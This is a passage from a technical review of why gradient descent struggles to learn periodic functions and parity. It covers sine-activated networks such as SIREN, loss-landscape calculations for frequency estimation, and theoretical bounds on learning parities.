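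In one test, the target was x mod 5, which has period 5. An ordinary network that received sin x and cos x, which have period 2π, had a loss of 2.08 after 200 passes through the data. The variance of x mod 5 is 25/12, or about 2.08, so this network did no better than always predicting the average. The Fourier Analysis Network reached a loss of 0.17.

Dong and colleagues used layers of 2,048 units and 10,000 training points per cycle, compared with 64 units and 100 points in Belcak and Wattenhofer's experiments. A layer that wide starts with hundreds of different frequencies, so some are likely to be close to the right one. This may account for part of the difference in results. The network's design seems to matter too, since the Snake network in Dong and colleagues' comparison extrapolated poorly.

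Dong and colleagues also report gains on ordinary tasks, such as time-series forecasting and text classification, and attribute them partly to hidden periodic patterns. Jeong and Kim (*How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?*, 2025) tested this explanation on a small classification task, distinguishing noisy sine waves from pure noise. Replacing a quarter of the ReLU units with sine units raised accuracy after six passes through the training data from 73% to 81%. Using cosine units instead lowered it from 76% to 68%.

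Tanh units, which are not periodic, worked as well as sine units. The inputs to the activations had a standard deviation below 1, so most fell on the part of the sine that looks like tanh. Jeong and Kim concluded that the sine units helped by keeping more units active, since a ReLU unit that always outputs 0 stops learning. After 60 passes, the advantage had shrunk to less than one percentage point. They did not test extrapolation, so their result does not contradict Dong and colleagues' plots of periodic functions. It does weaken the case that the gains on ordinary tasks come from periodicity.

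Sine activations can also fit the training data much better than ReLU without extrapolating well. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks trained on sin(x² + y²), a pattern of rings that get closer together further from the centre. The sine networks' training loss was 6 to 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. At distances from the centre beyond the training data, their error was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU, and the sine network with the best fit was among the worst at extrapolating. The target stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would have given a lower error than either kind of network. The rings are not periodic in the distance from the centre, so a sine activation is not the right structure for continuing them.

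### Searching for the period

The best method in Belcak and Wattenhofer's table searches for the period instead of learning it by gradient descent. It starts with eight small ReLU networks, each with its own guess p for the period. Each network receives x mod p, the position of x within a cycle of length p, so its output repeats every p. The method trains all eight, keeps those with the lowest error on held-out points from the training range, and tries new guesses between the good ones. It had the lowest error after ten rounds, but it also had an advantage because its guesses came from the same range as the true periods, 0.5 to 1.

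Held-out points are more useful for choosing a model when they lie at the edge of the data than in the middle. Aguilar and colleagues trained models based on a sine and cosine, on polynomials and on plain x, all on samples of sin x. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random points from the training range, chose the sine and cosine in 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. When they instead held out a strip just beyond the training points, the sine and cosine model was chosen in every trial, because the polynomials had already begun to drift away from the wave there.

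## One sine with one unknown frequency

Belcak and Wattenhofer got their lowest errors by searching for the period instead of learning it. A model with one trainable number, w, shows why gradient descent is so bad at finding it. The model is sin(wx) and the target is sin(vx), where v is the true angular frequency. Setting w = v makes the two equal for every x, inside and outside the training range, so the model can represent the target exactly and training only has to find w.

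### A million steps without progress

*Nevermind XOR*, a blog post from April 2022, describes this experiment. The target was sin(31x), the inputs were random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and the initial w was drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training used SGD for up to a million steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the loss never settled. Nine printed loss values range from 0.70 to 1.37 and average 1.00. When the author set w to 31 by hand, the loss was exactly 0.

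The experiment grew out of an attempt to model biological rhythms. The author trained networks to convert the number of seconds since a fixed moment into the digits on a clock, so that −1 gives 23:59:59. The training data were random moments from a span of 120 years. A SIREN (a network with sine activations, described below) essentially never converged at any frequency scale the author tried. A network with GELU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, did about as badly. Snake worked only when the data contained fewer full cycles than the network had parameters.

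Network size alone could explain the GELU result. There are 43,830 days in 120 years, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer would need about 88,000 units just to match the sign of one daily wave. Size can't explain why sin(wx) is hard to train, because that model needs only one parameter, w. The post attributes the difficulty to the derivative of the model's output with respect to w, which is x cos(wx). Its amplitude grows with the distance of x from zero, and its sign varies from one example to the next. This is true, but training depends on the average over all inputs, which we can calculate exactly for this model.

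### The loss as a function of w

Squaring the error gives sin²(wx) + sin²(vx) − 2 sin(wx) sin(vx). Suppose the inputs are uniform between −L and L, and write S(z) for sin(z)/z, with S(0) = 1. Then sin²(wx) averages 1/2 − sin(2wL)/(4wL), and the same holds for v. The product 2 sin(wx) sin(vx) equals cos((w − v)x) − cos((w + v)x), which averages S((w − v)L) − S((w + v)L). The expected loss is therefore

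1 − sin(2wL)/(4wL) − sin(2vL)/(4vL) − S((w − v)L) + S((w + v)L)

For the experiment, with v = 31 and L = 1,000, this gives:

| w | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| 31 | 0 |
| 31 ± 0.0045 | 1.22 |
| 31 ± 0.0077 | 0.87 |
| about 31 ± 0.1 | between 0.99 and 1.01 |
| about 1 | between 0.9996 and 1.0004 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

S(z) falls from 1 at z = 0 to its minimum of −0.22 at z ≈ 4.49. The loss therefore rises on both sides of the true frequency until w is 4.49/L away, and moving downhill leads to the true frequency only from a start inside this basin. Here the basin extends 0.0045 on each side. If w started uniformly between 0 and 62, it would land in the basin about once in 7,000 tries. From a standard normal start it practically never does, because the true frequency, 31, is 31 standard deviations from the mean.

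If the data cover n cycles, the first guess has to be within a fraction 1.43/n of the true frequency, which is 14% for ten cycles and 0.0145% for the 9,868 cycles in the experiment. On the clock problem, a first guess at the length of the day would have to be right to within about three seconds. This fits the result for Belcak and Wattenhofer's single Snake unit, which started up to 30% away from its target and usually missed it.

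Outside the basin, the loss has ripples that flatten into a plateau. Near w = 1, the ripples that depend on the target are only about 1/30,000 high. The model's own term, sin(2wL)/(4wL), which doesn't depend on v, makes ripples about eight times as high. Each ripple is 0.003 wide, so the slope keeps changing sign, and its average over a few ripples doesn't show that 31 lies to the right. The loss also dips at w = 0, where the model always outputs 0 and has a loss of 0.5, compared with about 1 for a wave with the wrong frequency.

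*Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2022) plots losses of this kind for short and long signals. With 32 samples, the loss has local minima across the whole range of frequencies. With 2,048 samples the ripples are much smaller, and in the limit of an infinitely long signal the loss is zero at the right frequency and constant everywhere else. A longer signal determines the frequency more precisely but makes it harder to find by gradient descent.

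Sine units are difficult to train because of the ripples in the loss, since almost all of their minima are bad. Ziyin and colleagues blame the endless copies of each minimum, but these would do no harm by themselves because the copies are equally good.

### Steps larger than the basin

The learning rate in the blog experiment was also too high, which the post doesn't mention. Close to the true frequency, the loss is about (w − v)²L²/6, so one step of gradient descent multiplies the error w − v by 1 − ηL²/3. With η = 0.0001 and L = 1,000, that factor is about −32. A run that started at w = 31.0001 would leave the basin within two steps. The run that started at w = 31 stayed there only because the slope at that point is exactly zero for every example. The learning rate would have to be below 0.000006 for w to settle.

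w was wandering at random, not stuck in a ripple. The scatter of the printed losses is about what batches of 20 examples would produce. With batches of that size, gradient noise moves w by roughly 0.016 per step, more than the full width of the basin. A learning rate of 0.000003 would let w settle if it ever reached the basin, but wandering a distance of 30 would then take around four billion steps. The failure is real, and a better learning rate would not have fixed it, but the post's claim that SGD cannot train networks to approximate periodic functions is too broad for this evidence.

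### Searching first

Other methods solve the same problem in moments. One is to test every w from 0 to 62 in steps of 0.002, which makes 31,000 candidates. Some candidate is always within 0.001 of the true frequency, and its expected loss is at most 0.16. On 100 random inputs, a wrong candidate's loss is typically 1 ± 0.11, so the right one is easy to identify. The search evaluates the model 3.1 million times, compared with about 20 million for a million SGD steps with batches of 20.

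With evenly spaced inputs, a Fourier transform is even faster. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so about 40,000 samples between −1,000 and 1,000 are enough for frequencies up to 62. The transform gives the strength of about 20,000 frequencies spaced 0.003 apart, and the strongest is close enough to the true one to be well inside the basin.

According to Hayes and colleagues, the most common approach in signal processing is to estimate the frequency roughly with a search or a transform, then refine it by optimisation. Once the frequency is right, the amplitude is easy to fit because the model is linear in it and the loss is convex.

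### Widening the window

Gradient descent can also find the frequency by itself if training starts with only a short stretch of the wave. Between −0.05 and 0.05, sin(31x) rises through a single half-cycle from −1 to 1. A w that is too small gives a curve that is too flat, and the loss falls steadily as w rises towards 31. The formula gives about −44 and 118 as the edges of the basin, so a standard normal start is well inside. The loss has small slopes because the inputs are small, so the learning rate can be very large. With η = 600, the first step takes w from 1 to about 24.

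Once w has settled, we can widen the window tenfold and continue from there:

| Window (−L to L) | Cycles in the window | Starts that lead to 31 | Largest stable learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = 0.05 | 0.5 | −44 to 118 | 5,900 |
| L = 0.5 | 4.9 | 22 to 40 | 25 |
| L = 5 | 49 | 30.1 to 31.9 | 0.24 |
| L = 50 | 493 | 30.91 to 31.09 | 0.0024 |
| L = 500 | 4,934 | 30.991 to 31.009 | 0.000024 |
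| L = 1,000 | 9,868 | 30.9955 to 31.0045 | 0.000006 |

Each basin is about a tenth as wide as the one before, so each stage has to bring w close enough to the true frequency to land in the next basin. Moderate noise doesn't prevent this. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100 inputs per window, the first stage leaves w uncertain by about 4, and the next basin has a half-width of 9. The margin is larger in later stages.

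Unlike the grid search, the method needs data in the short windows. The blog's program could draw new inputs from any range, but a fixed set of 100,000 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000 would have only about five between −0.05 and 0.05.

Hayes and colleagues get a similar effect without changing the data. They replace the wave with a decaying one, |z|ⁿ cos(n∠z), where n is the sample number and z is a complex number with size |z| and angle ∠z, which is the frequency. If |z| is 0.9, the wave fades to 1% of its height after 44 samples, so the model in effect fits only the beginning of the signal, where the basin is wide. Gradient descent can move z inward, turn it to the right angle, and then move it back out to |z| = 1, where the wave no longer decays.

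They tested this on 2,000 noisy waves of 4,096 samples each. At that length, a plain sinusoid would have to start in a basin covering roughly 1/1,100 of the frequency range they used. With squared loss on the signal itself, the decaying model was nearly as accurate as methods that don't use gradients. On mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 waves, the loss of an ordinary sinusoidal model barely moved in 100,000 steps, while the decaying model found the waves one after another. It did slightly worse with more waves, apparently because several of its components sometimes combined to match the same wave.

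### Networks of sine units

In a network with sine activations, training has to find a frequency for every first-layer unit. In 2017, Giambattista Parascandolo, Heikki Huttunen and Tuomas Virtanen analysed the loss for such a network with one hidden layer. Analytics India Magazine's *Examining The Sine Wave As An Alternate Activation Function For Neural Networks* reports that they found three terms of the form S(z), one of which favours weights around zero, and that adding a bias or an amplitude leaves the ripples in place. The formula for the one-number model has the same three terms in w, and the one centred on zero produces the dip at w = 0.

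By the same account, small starting weights reduce the problem. They also keep each unit in the nearly straight middle part of the sine, where it behaves like tanh. Ziyin and colleagues found that a sine network performed about as well as a tanh network on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, so periodicity probably contributes little on such tasks.

Wen, Huang and Dahlsten (2024), in *Quantum Sinusoidal Neural Networks*, mapped the loss of the next smallest model, sin(w₁x) + sin(w₂x), on four examples of 2 sin x. In the region they plot, the loss has eight local minima and one global minimum, at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Most of 20 random starts got stuck at a higher loss.

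They also trained larger sine networks on 200 points of sin x + sin 2x + … + sin 5x, with 200 random starts for each size. In many settings, more than 95% of the runs ended in what they call a bad local minimum. They count a run as bad if its final loss is more than twice the best loss they found and exceeds it by at least 0.0001, so the figure could include runs that were still improving after 300 passes through the data. Their networks also add up the outputs of the last layer, with no output weights to adjust the amplitudes. Adjusting those weights is the one part of the problem that gradient descent handles well.

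### SIREN

The best-known sine network is SIREN (sinusoidal representation network). Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues designed it to store a signal, such as an image or a sound, in a network's weights (*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, 2020). Every hidden layer applies a sine to its weighted sums, and the output layer is linear. The derivative of a SIREN is also a SIREN, because the derivative of a sine is a shifted sine. This makes SIRENs useful for physics equations, which relate a function to its derivatives.

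SIREN's success depends on its starting weights. With carelessly chosen ones, Sitzmann and colleagues got poor accuracy and slow training. Their scheme has two parts:

- In later layers, each unit with n inputs draws its weights uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n). The variance of such a weight is 2/n, and the inputs, being sines, have variance about 1/2, so the weighted sum has variance n × 2/n × 1/2 = 1 at every depth.
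- In the first layer, the weights are multiplied by a frequency scale ω₀, which they set to 30. For a single input between −1 and 1, the starting frequencies are then spread evenly from −30 to 30, and the fastest waves make about 9.5 cycles across the interval.

*Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a signal-processing review, describes a refinement that applies the scale ω₀ to every layer by writing each weight W as ω₀ times a smaller trainable number. The network's output is the same as before, but training is faster. With plain gradient descent and ω₀ = 30, the slope with respect to the smaller number is 30 times as large, and each change in that number moves W by 30 times as much, so the effective step in W is 900 times as large.

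### Why many starting frequencies help

For L = 1, the basin around a frequency has a half-width of 4.49. If a first layer has 256 units with frequencies spread between −30 and 30, about 77 of them start inside the basin of a typical target frequency in that range. The network doesn't need to change their frequencies, because on a bounded interval it can build the target from waves with nearby frequencies by adjusting their output weights.

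*Tuning the Frequencies* (2024) relies on this explicitly. It treats the starting frequencies as a sample of the spectrum, keeps them fixed, and trains the amplitudes. Most of the starting frequencies are low and a few are high, because deeper layers create new ones from their sums and differences. For example, a second layer can produce 19 and 21 from 1 and 20. *Understanding Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2022) shows that, with weights as small as SIREN's, complicated combinations have small amplitudes, so a SIREN should fit mainly low frequencies early in training.

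The range of starting frequencies still has to include the target frequency. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, note that users have to adjust ω₀ to the architecture and to the highest frequency the samples can represent. *Spectral Bottleneck in Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2025) examines signals of 65,536 samples whose slowest waves make 8,192 cycles. At the start of training, most of the power in a SIREN's hidden layers is at low frequencies. With ω₀ = 30, the first layer reaches fewer than ten cycles, so no unit starts near the signal's frequencies.

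Random starting frequencies are also less likely to work when the window is long, because the basins shrink while the range of frequencies stays the same. In the blog's problem, if 256 units had frequencies spread uniformly between 0 and 62, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one started in the basin. Raising that chance to 95% would take around 20,000 units. The number of units needed grows in proportion to the number of cycles in the data, which probably explains why Snake stopped working on the clock problem once there were more cycles than parameters. The clock's seconds digit repeats every ten seconds, or almost 380 million times in 120 years.

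### Depth and frequencies that nobody asked for

Deeper SIRENs have the opposite problem. They learn high frequencies quickly but also add ones that the signal doesn't contain, which appear as noise between the training points. Combette and colleagues trace this to the original scheme for setting the starting weights, which rests on approximations and doesn't control how gradients grow with depth. Their formulas imply that the original weights enlarge the gradient by about 10% per layer in very wide networks.

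They propose narrower starting weights for the later layers, between −√(3/n) and √(3/n), with zero biases, so that gradients neither grow nor shrink. In one test, they trained networks with ten hidden layers of 256 units on a 128 × 128 pixel image, then had them produce the same image at 512 × 512. Most of the other designs, including the original SIREN, produced noisy artefacts, while theirs kept edges sharp. The user still has to choose ω₀. The new scheme controls which frequencies are present at the start, but doesn't make gradient descent better at finding a missing one.

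### Fitting the window without finding the frequency

A blend of neighbouring frequencies can match a wave inside the training range but drift away from it outside. In *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks*, Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2022) tried to make a sine network recover the actual frequency. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 points of a wave between 0 and 10. When they drew the starting frequencies from a standard normal distribution, almost none were high, and the networks failed to extrapolate. Spacing the starting frequencies evenly, π/10 apart, fixed the shortage of high frequencies, because five or six of them then fall in the basin of any frequency in the range they cover.

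The trained network still spread the wave over many units with slightly different frequencies. Its training error was very low, but its error over a range 99 times as long was high. Robin and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favours one unit over several and fades out during training. It subtracts e⁻ʳ from the loss for each unit with amplitude r. Two units with amplitude 1 subtract 0.74 in total, while one unit with amplitude 2 and one with amplitude 0 subtract 1.14, so the second arrangement is favoured. A penalty on the sum of the amplitudes would be the same for both.

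With both changes, the network continued a wave beyond 100 periods with errors several orders of magnitude lower than the other networks'. On a signal made of 25 related frequencies, its error grew with distance because the learned frequencies were not quite exact multiples of one another.

Robin and colleagues also compared their method with a periodogram, which measures the strength of each frequency in the data and picks the strongest. Their network took 13 minutes per estimate with 100 samples and 20 minutes with 1,000, while the periodogram took less than a second. They present their experiments as simple counterexamples to conjectures in machine learning theory and do not claim that the method is ready for realistic tasks.

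## Many inputs: parity, the larger relatives of XOR

The sine model in the last section had to find one unknown number, while a parity learner has to find an unknown subset of its inputs. The input is a list of d bits, each a fair coin flip. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the case where d = 2 and the subset contains both bits. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and each gives a different parity function.

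### A wave sampled at whole numbers

Let s be the sum of the chosen bits. Since cos πs is 1 for even s and −1 for odd s,

parity = (1 − cos πs)/2

XOR samples this wave at s = 0, 1 and 2, and parity on k chosen bits samples it at k + 1 points, which span k/2 cycles. A single cosine unit can represent parity with a weight of π on each chosen bit and 0 on the others.

A ReLU network can extend the XOR tent into a zigzag:

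ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

With k units, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, ... up to s = k. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses a slightly larger network, with about 3d/2 units. Three ReLU units with kinks at 2i − 1/2, 2i and 2i + 1/2 and output weights 1, −2 and 1 make a narrow tent over the even number 2i, and their weighted sum is zero at all other whole numbers. One tent for each even number from 2 to d takes 3d/2 units, and one more unit covers s = 0. A network with 30 inputs therefore needs 46 units, whichever subset was chosen.

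In the rest of this section, an input is 1 for a bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1, and the label y is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. The label is then the product of the chosen inputs.

### Thirty inputs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of the d inputs and trained a network on its parity, using one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units and the hinge loss. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time, although its 300 hidden units were more than six times as many as it needed to compute the parity.

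They attribute the failure to the gradient being almost the same for every subset, so following it cannot lead to the right one. They do not blame bad local minima or saddle points.

### The gradient-variance bound

Take the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², and write g for the derivative of the network's output f with respect to one weight. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is

(average of f × g) − (average of y × g)

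Only the second average, the correlation between the label and g, depends on which subset defines the target.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which is 1 and −1 equally often. A learner that has found 29 of the 30 chosen bits is therefore right exactly 50% of the time and gets no sign that it is close.

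No function g can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets, because the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². Similarly, the squared coordinates of an arrow add up to its squared length. For example, let g be 1 when two input bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its correlations with the four parities are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, and their squares add up to 1/4, which is also the average of g².

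If the target is drawn at random from a set H of |H| such functions, the average squared correlation is therefore at most the average of g² divided by |H|. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

variance of the gradient over the targets ≤ G²/|H|

G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the vector of derivatives g. For parities, the bound is G²/2ᵈ. The bound also holds for classification losses such as the hinge loss.

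With two inputs, the bound is G²/4, which is no obstacle. With 30 inputs, the gradient typically differs from its average over all subsets by at most G/32,768. SGD estimates the gradient from n random examples with an error of roughly G/√n, so it needs about a billion examples to detect that difference in a single step. With 100 inputs, the difference is at most about G/10¹⁵.

The proof uses no property of the network except G, so adding layers or units does not help unless it makes G enormous. The bound is an average over targets, so at any given weights the gradient can still be large for a few subsets, such as one whose parity the network already nearly computes. A randomly chosen subset is very unlikely to be one of them.

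### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical-query algorithms in the 1990s. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It can then choose another function, but it never receives individual examples. Gradient descent on the exact loss fits this description, because every slope is an average over the data.

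Kearns proved that no statistical-query algorithm can learn parities efficiently, because of the same limit on correlations. Since y is either 1 or −1, every query can be written as a part that ignores the label plus y times some function of x. That function correlates by more than τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For all the others, the average of the part that ignores the label is an accurate enough answer, so each query can rule out at most 1/τ² subsets. With 100 inputs and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ subsets, so checking them all would take about 10²⁴ queries.

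An algorithm that sees individual examples can do far better. Going back to bits of 0 and 1, let vᵢ be 1 if bit i is chosen and 0 if not. Suppose there are three bits and three examples:

| Input | Count of chosen 1s | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0) | odd | v₁ + v₂ is odd |
| (0, 1, 1) | odd | v₂ + v₃ is odd |
| (1, 1, 1) | even | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even |

Comparing the first and third equations gives v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the chosen bits are the first and the third. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, using arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. With 100 inputs, 110 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and solving the equations takes roughly a million elementary steps.

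Gaussian elimination needs correct labels. If 10% of them are wrong, an equation made by adding up 50 examples is right only 50.0007% of the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers believe finding a small subset inherently takes a lot of computation when there is even a little noise, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this.

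### Two chosen bits among many

Parity is much easier to learn when it depends on only a few of the input bits. With 1,000 inputs there are only 499,500 possible pairs, and when parity depends on two bits, the gradient also points towards the right pair.

The slope for the weight wᵢ of a ReLU unit depends on the average of y × xᵢ over the examples that activate the unit. If input i is chosen, multiplying by xᵢ removes it from the product, so y × xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 chosen inputs. If input i is not chosen, y × xᵢ is the parity of k + 1 inputs. Whether a unit is active usually correlates more with the smaller parity, so the chosen inputs tend to get larger slopes.

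Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the chosen pair. The slope for w₁ depends on how strongly the unit's activity correlates with x₂, which is roughly proportional to w₂. Likewise, the slope for w₂ is roughly proportional to w₁. Either the sum or the difference of the two weights therefore grows exponentially, depending on the sign of the unit's output weight. The slope for any other weight involves a product of three small weights, so that weight hardly changes at first.

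*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) turns this kind of argument into a theorem about ordinary training. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and minibatch SGD trains both layers at once with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The number of examples it needs grows as d times a power of log d. A network in the neural tangent kernel regime needs about d² examples, because the weights of its units cannot turn towards the chosen pair.

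The proof follows training through two phases. The first starts near a saddle point and takes a number of steps proportional to log d. During this phase, the network's output is close to zero and the units evolve almost independently. In the second phase, the units that have found the pair outgrow the rest because their input and output weights reinforce each other. Only a small fraction of the units need to find the pair. The theorem holds for large enough d and leaves the power of log d unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a particular problem needs.

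### A few chosen bits and a sudden jump

The number of ways to choose k bits out of d grows roughly as dᵏ when k is small. Statistical-query algorithms with a constant tolerance need about dᵏ queries, and Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps SGD needs grows similarly.

The experiments covered every combination of 10, 20 or 30 inputs, two to four chosen bits and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, with fresh random examples at every step. The 15 network designs included ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and a single sine unit. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. With batches of 16 or more, even ReLU networks with only k hidden units succeeded, where k is the number of chosen bits and the fewest units that can represent the target.

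The sine unit's correlation with the label has an exact formula, which shows why a few chosen bits are manageable and many are not. For inputs of 1 and −1, the correlation is the product of sin wᵢ over the chosen inputs and cos wⱼ over the others, times a factor between −1 and 1 set by the bias. With 30 inputs and every weight at 0.3, this product is about 0.0075 for three chosen bits and about 10⁻¹⁶ for thirty. With three chosen bits, the correlation is also about ten times as sensitive to a chosen weight as to any other, so gradient descent strengthens the right weights.

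In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues reproduced this jump in a simplified network. It splits the inputs into k groups, each with one chosen input, and multiplies together one weighted sum per group. If all the weights start at 1, gradient descent with very small steps leaves the other weights unchanged, while the weight u on each chosen input grows at the rate uᵏ⁻¹. We can solve this equation for four groups of 100 inputs each:

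| Weight u on each chosen input | Share of the total time that has passed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 50.002% |
| 3 | 89% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The total time is when u would become infinite. The weights grow throughout, but accuracy barely improves until u is about as large as the combined effect of the 99 other inputs in the group. The sign must also be right in every group, so small advantages in the four groups multiply into a tiny one.

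SGD could in principle have found the subset by stumbling around at random. Barak and colleagues give several reasons why it did not:

- In a million runs of one setup, none finished much earlier than usual, whereas a random search sometimes succeeds on its first few tries.
- The time to success depended on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples came up.
- Wider networks did not speed up learning in proportion to their width, as they would if each unit searched separately.
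- The largest change in any weight since the start grew steadily while the accuracy was flat.

Their theorem for ReLU networks covers less than the experiments. It requires a special initialization with weights of 1 and −1 and batches of about dᵏ examples, while in the experiments even a batch size of 1 worked. The experiments also had few inputs, and the number of training steps grew faster than the original trend when there were more. Another of their theorems shows that a fixed kernel with no more features than these small networks have weights cannot fit every sparse parity, so the networks must have learned by changing their hidden units.

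### Single examples instead of averages

The gradient-variance bound and Kearns's theorem apply to exact or nearly exact averages, whereas small-batch SGD uses individual examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this access to individual examples to make SGD imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Their network's starting weights do not depend on the target, and the method still works with some noise in the gradients. If the gradients are instead averaged over all the data, with the same kind of noise, no network of reasonable size learns random parities, whatever its starting weights.

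The largest batch at which SGD keeps this ability depends on how precisely the computer stores the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, limit every component of the gradient to between −1 and 1, then round it to a multiple of ρ. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples. If it is far above log(d)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. What SGD can do at batch sizes in between is undecided.

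A batch of 100 needs a precision finer than 1/800, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic far exceeds. Kearns's theorem alone therefore does not explain why ordinary SGD fails on parity. The networks that escape the theorem's limit are artificial, with starting weights that nobody would use in practice.

### A fixed subset and the starting weights

Ordinary networks have just as much trouble with parity when we know in advance that all d bits are chosen, but neither the gradient-variance bound nor the statistical-query argument explains why. Only one target is then possible, so the bound is G²/1, and a statistical-query algorithm can output the answer without making any queries.

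Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give an explanation that applies to any single large subset. They analyze ReLU networks with one hidden layer and starting weights drawn from a bell curve, trained by gradient descent on exact averages with random noise added at every step. The loss is minus the correlation between the output and the label. The slope for each hidden weight again depends on how the unit's activity correlates with a parity, and for random weights this correlation is typically exponentially small in k, the number of chosen bits. The weights therefore drift almost entirely at random, and the correlation between the output and the label stays below e^(−k/18) with high probability.

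Because of its constants, the theorem applies to the full parity only from about 2,400 bits, given 10d hidden units, a million steps, and a standard deviation of 1 for the starting weights and the noise. In experiments, training already fails at around 30 bits. The theorem also does not cover SGD, or squared loss for networks with a hidden layer. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that learning parities is hard for an extremely broad class of networks, but which networks belong to that class is an open problem.

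The result depends on drawing the initial weights from a bell curve. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer does learn the full parity if every hidden weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit's weighted sum is d minus twice the number of positions where the weight and the input differ. The sum therefore determines whether that number is even or odd, which gives the label up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. Only the output weights then need training, and one exact gradient step is enough if the network has on the order of d⁴ hidden units, or d² if the activation is clipped at 5.

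Starting weights near 1 and −1 also work if their random deviations have a standard deviation of at most about 1/d. If the starting weights are instead drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, accuracy under the same noisy training stays at chance for any reasonable number of steps. What happens between these two cases is unsettled. The ±1 start puts every input into every weighted sum, so it suits a target that uses all or nearly all of the inputs, but it does not help when the target uses a random subset that leaves out many of them.

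### Unfair coins and extra labels

All these results assume that the bits are fair coin flips. In the experiment by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz from the first section, the network learned the parity of five bits once each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. The five bits were hidden among 128 inputs, so there were about 265 million possible subsets.

The slight bias creates a path to the solution. If an input is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, its average is 0.2. Multiplying the label by some of the chosen inputs leaves the product of the rest, so the label's average product with the parity of j of the five is 0.2 raised to the power 5 − j:

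| Chosen inputs found so far | Fair bits | Biased bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

When the bits are biased, each additional input makes the partial answer five times as informative. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, for most distributions with independent bits, training one layer at a time can use such partial correlations to learn the parity of about log d bits.

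Labels for the intermediate steps help in a similar way. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to predict the parity of the slopes in k images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. A network that was also given each line's slope as a label during training did better after 2,500 steps than a network trained only on the parity did after 20,000. When k was large enough, the network trained only on the parity made no visible progress.

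### Hardness without bad minima

Parity can be hard to learn even without the bad local minima that trap some small XOR networks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, in which a tree of small units passes results up to a single output. Each unit's output is linear in each of its inputs separately, as a product is. These networks can represent every parity with two numbers on each connection, so Kearns's theorem means that gradient descent on exact averages cannot efficiently learn every function they can represent.

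Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that the loss has no bad local minima among minimum-norm weights, the smallest weights that compute a given function. If the weights start with minimum norm, gradient descent with very small steps keeps them that way. From any other weights that do not fit the target, there is still a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from extremely flat saddle points. For the full parity of n bits, they identify one where every entry in the network is 1/2. At a small distance r from it, the loss is lower by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. The loss does decrease in some direction, but the slope near the saddle is far too small for gradient descent to follow in a reasonable time. They have not shown that training from a random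 start passes near this saddle, and their theorems cover tree tensor networks, not ReLU networks.

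## Many inputs: a sine of one hidden direction

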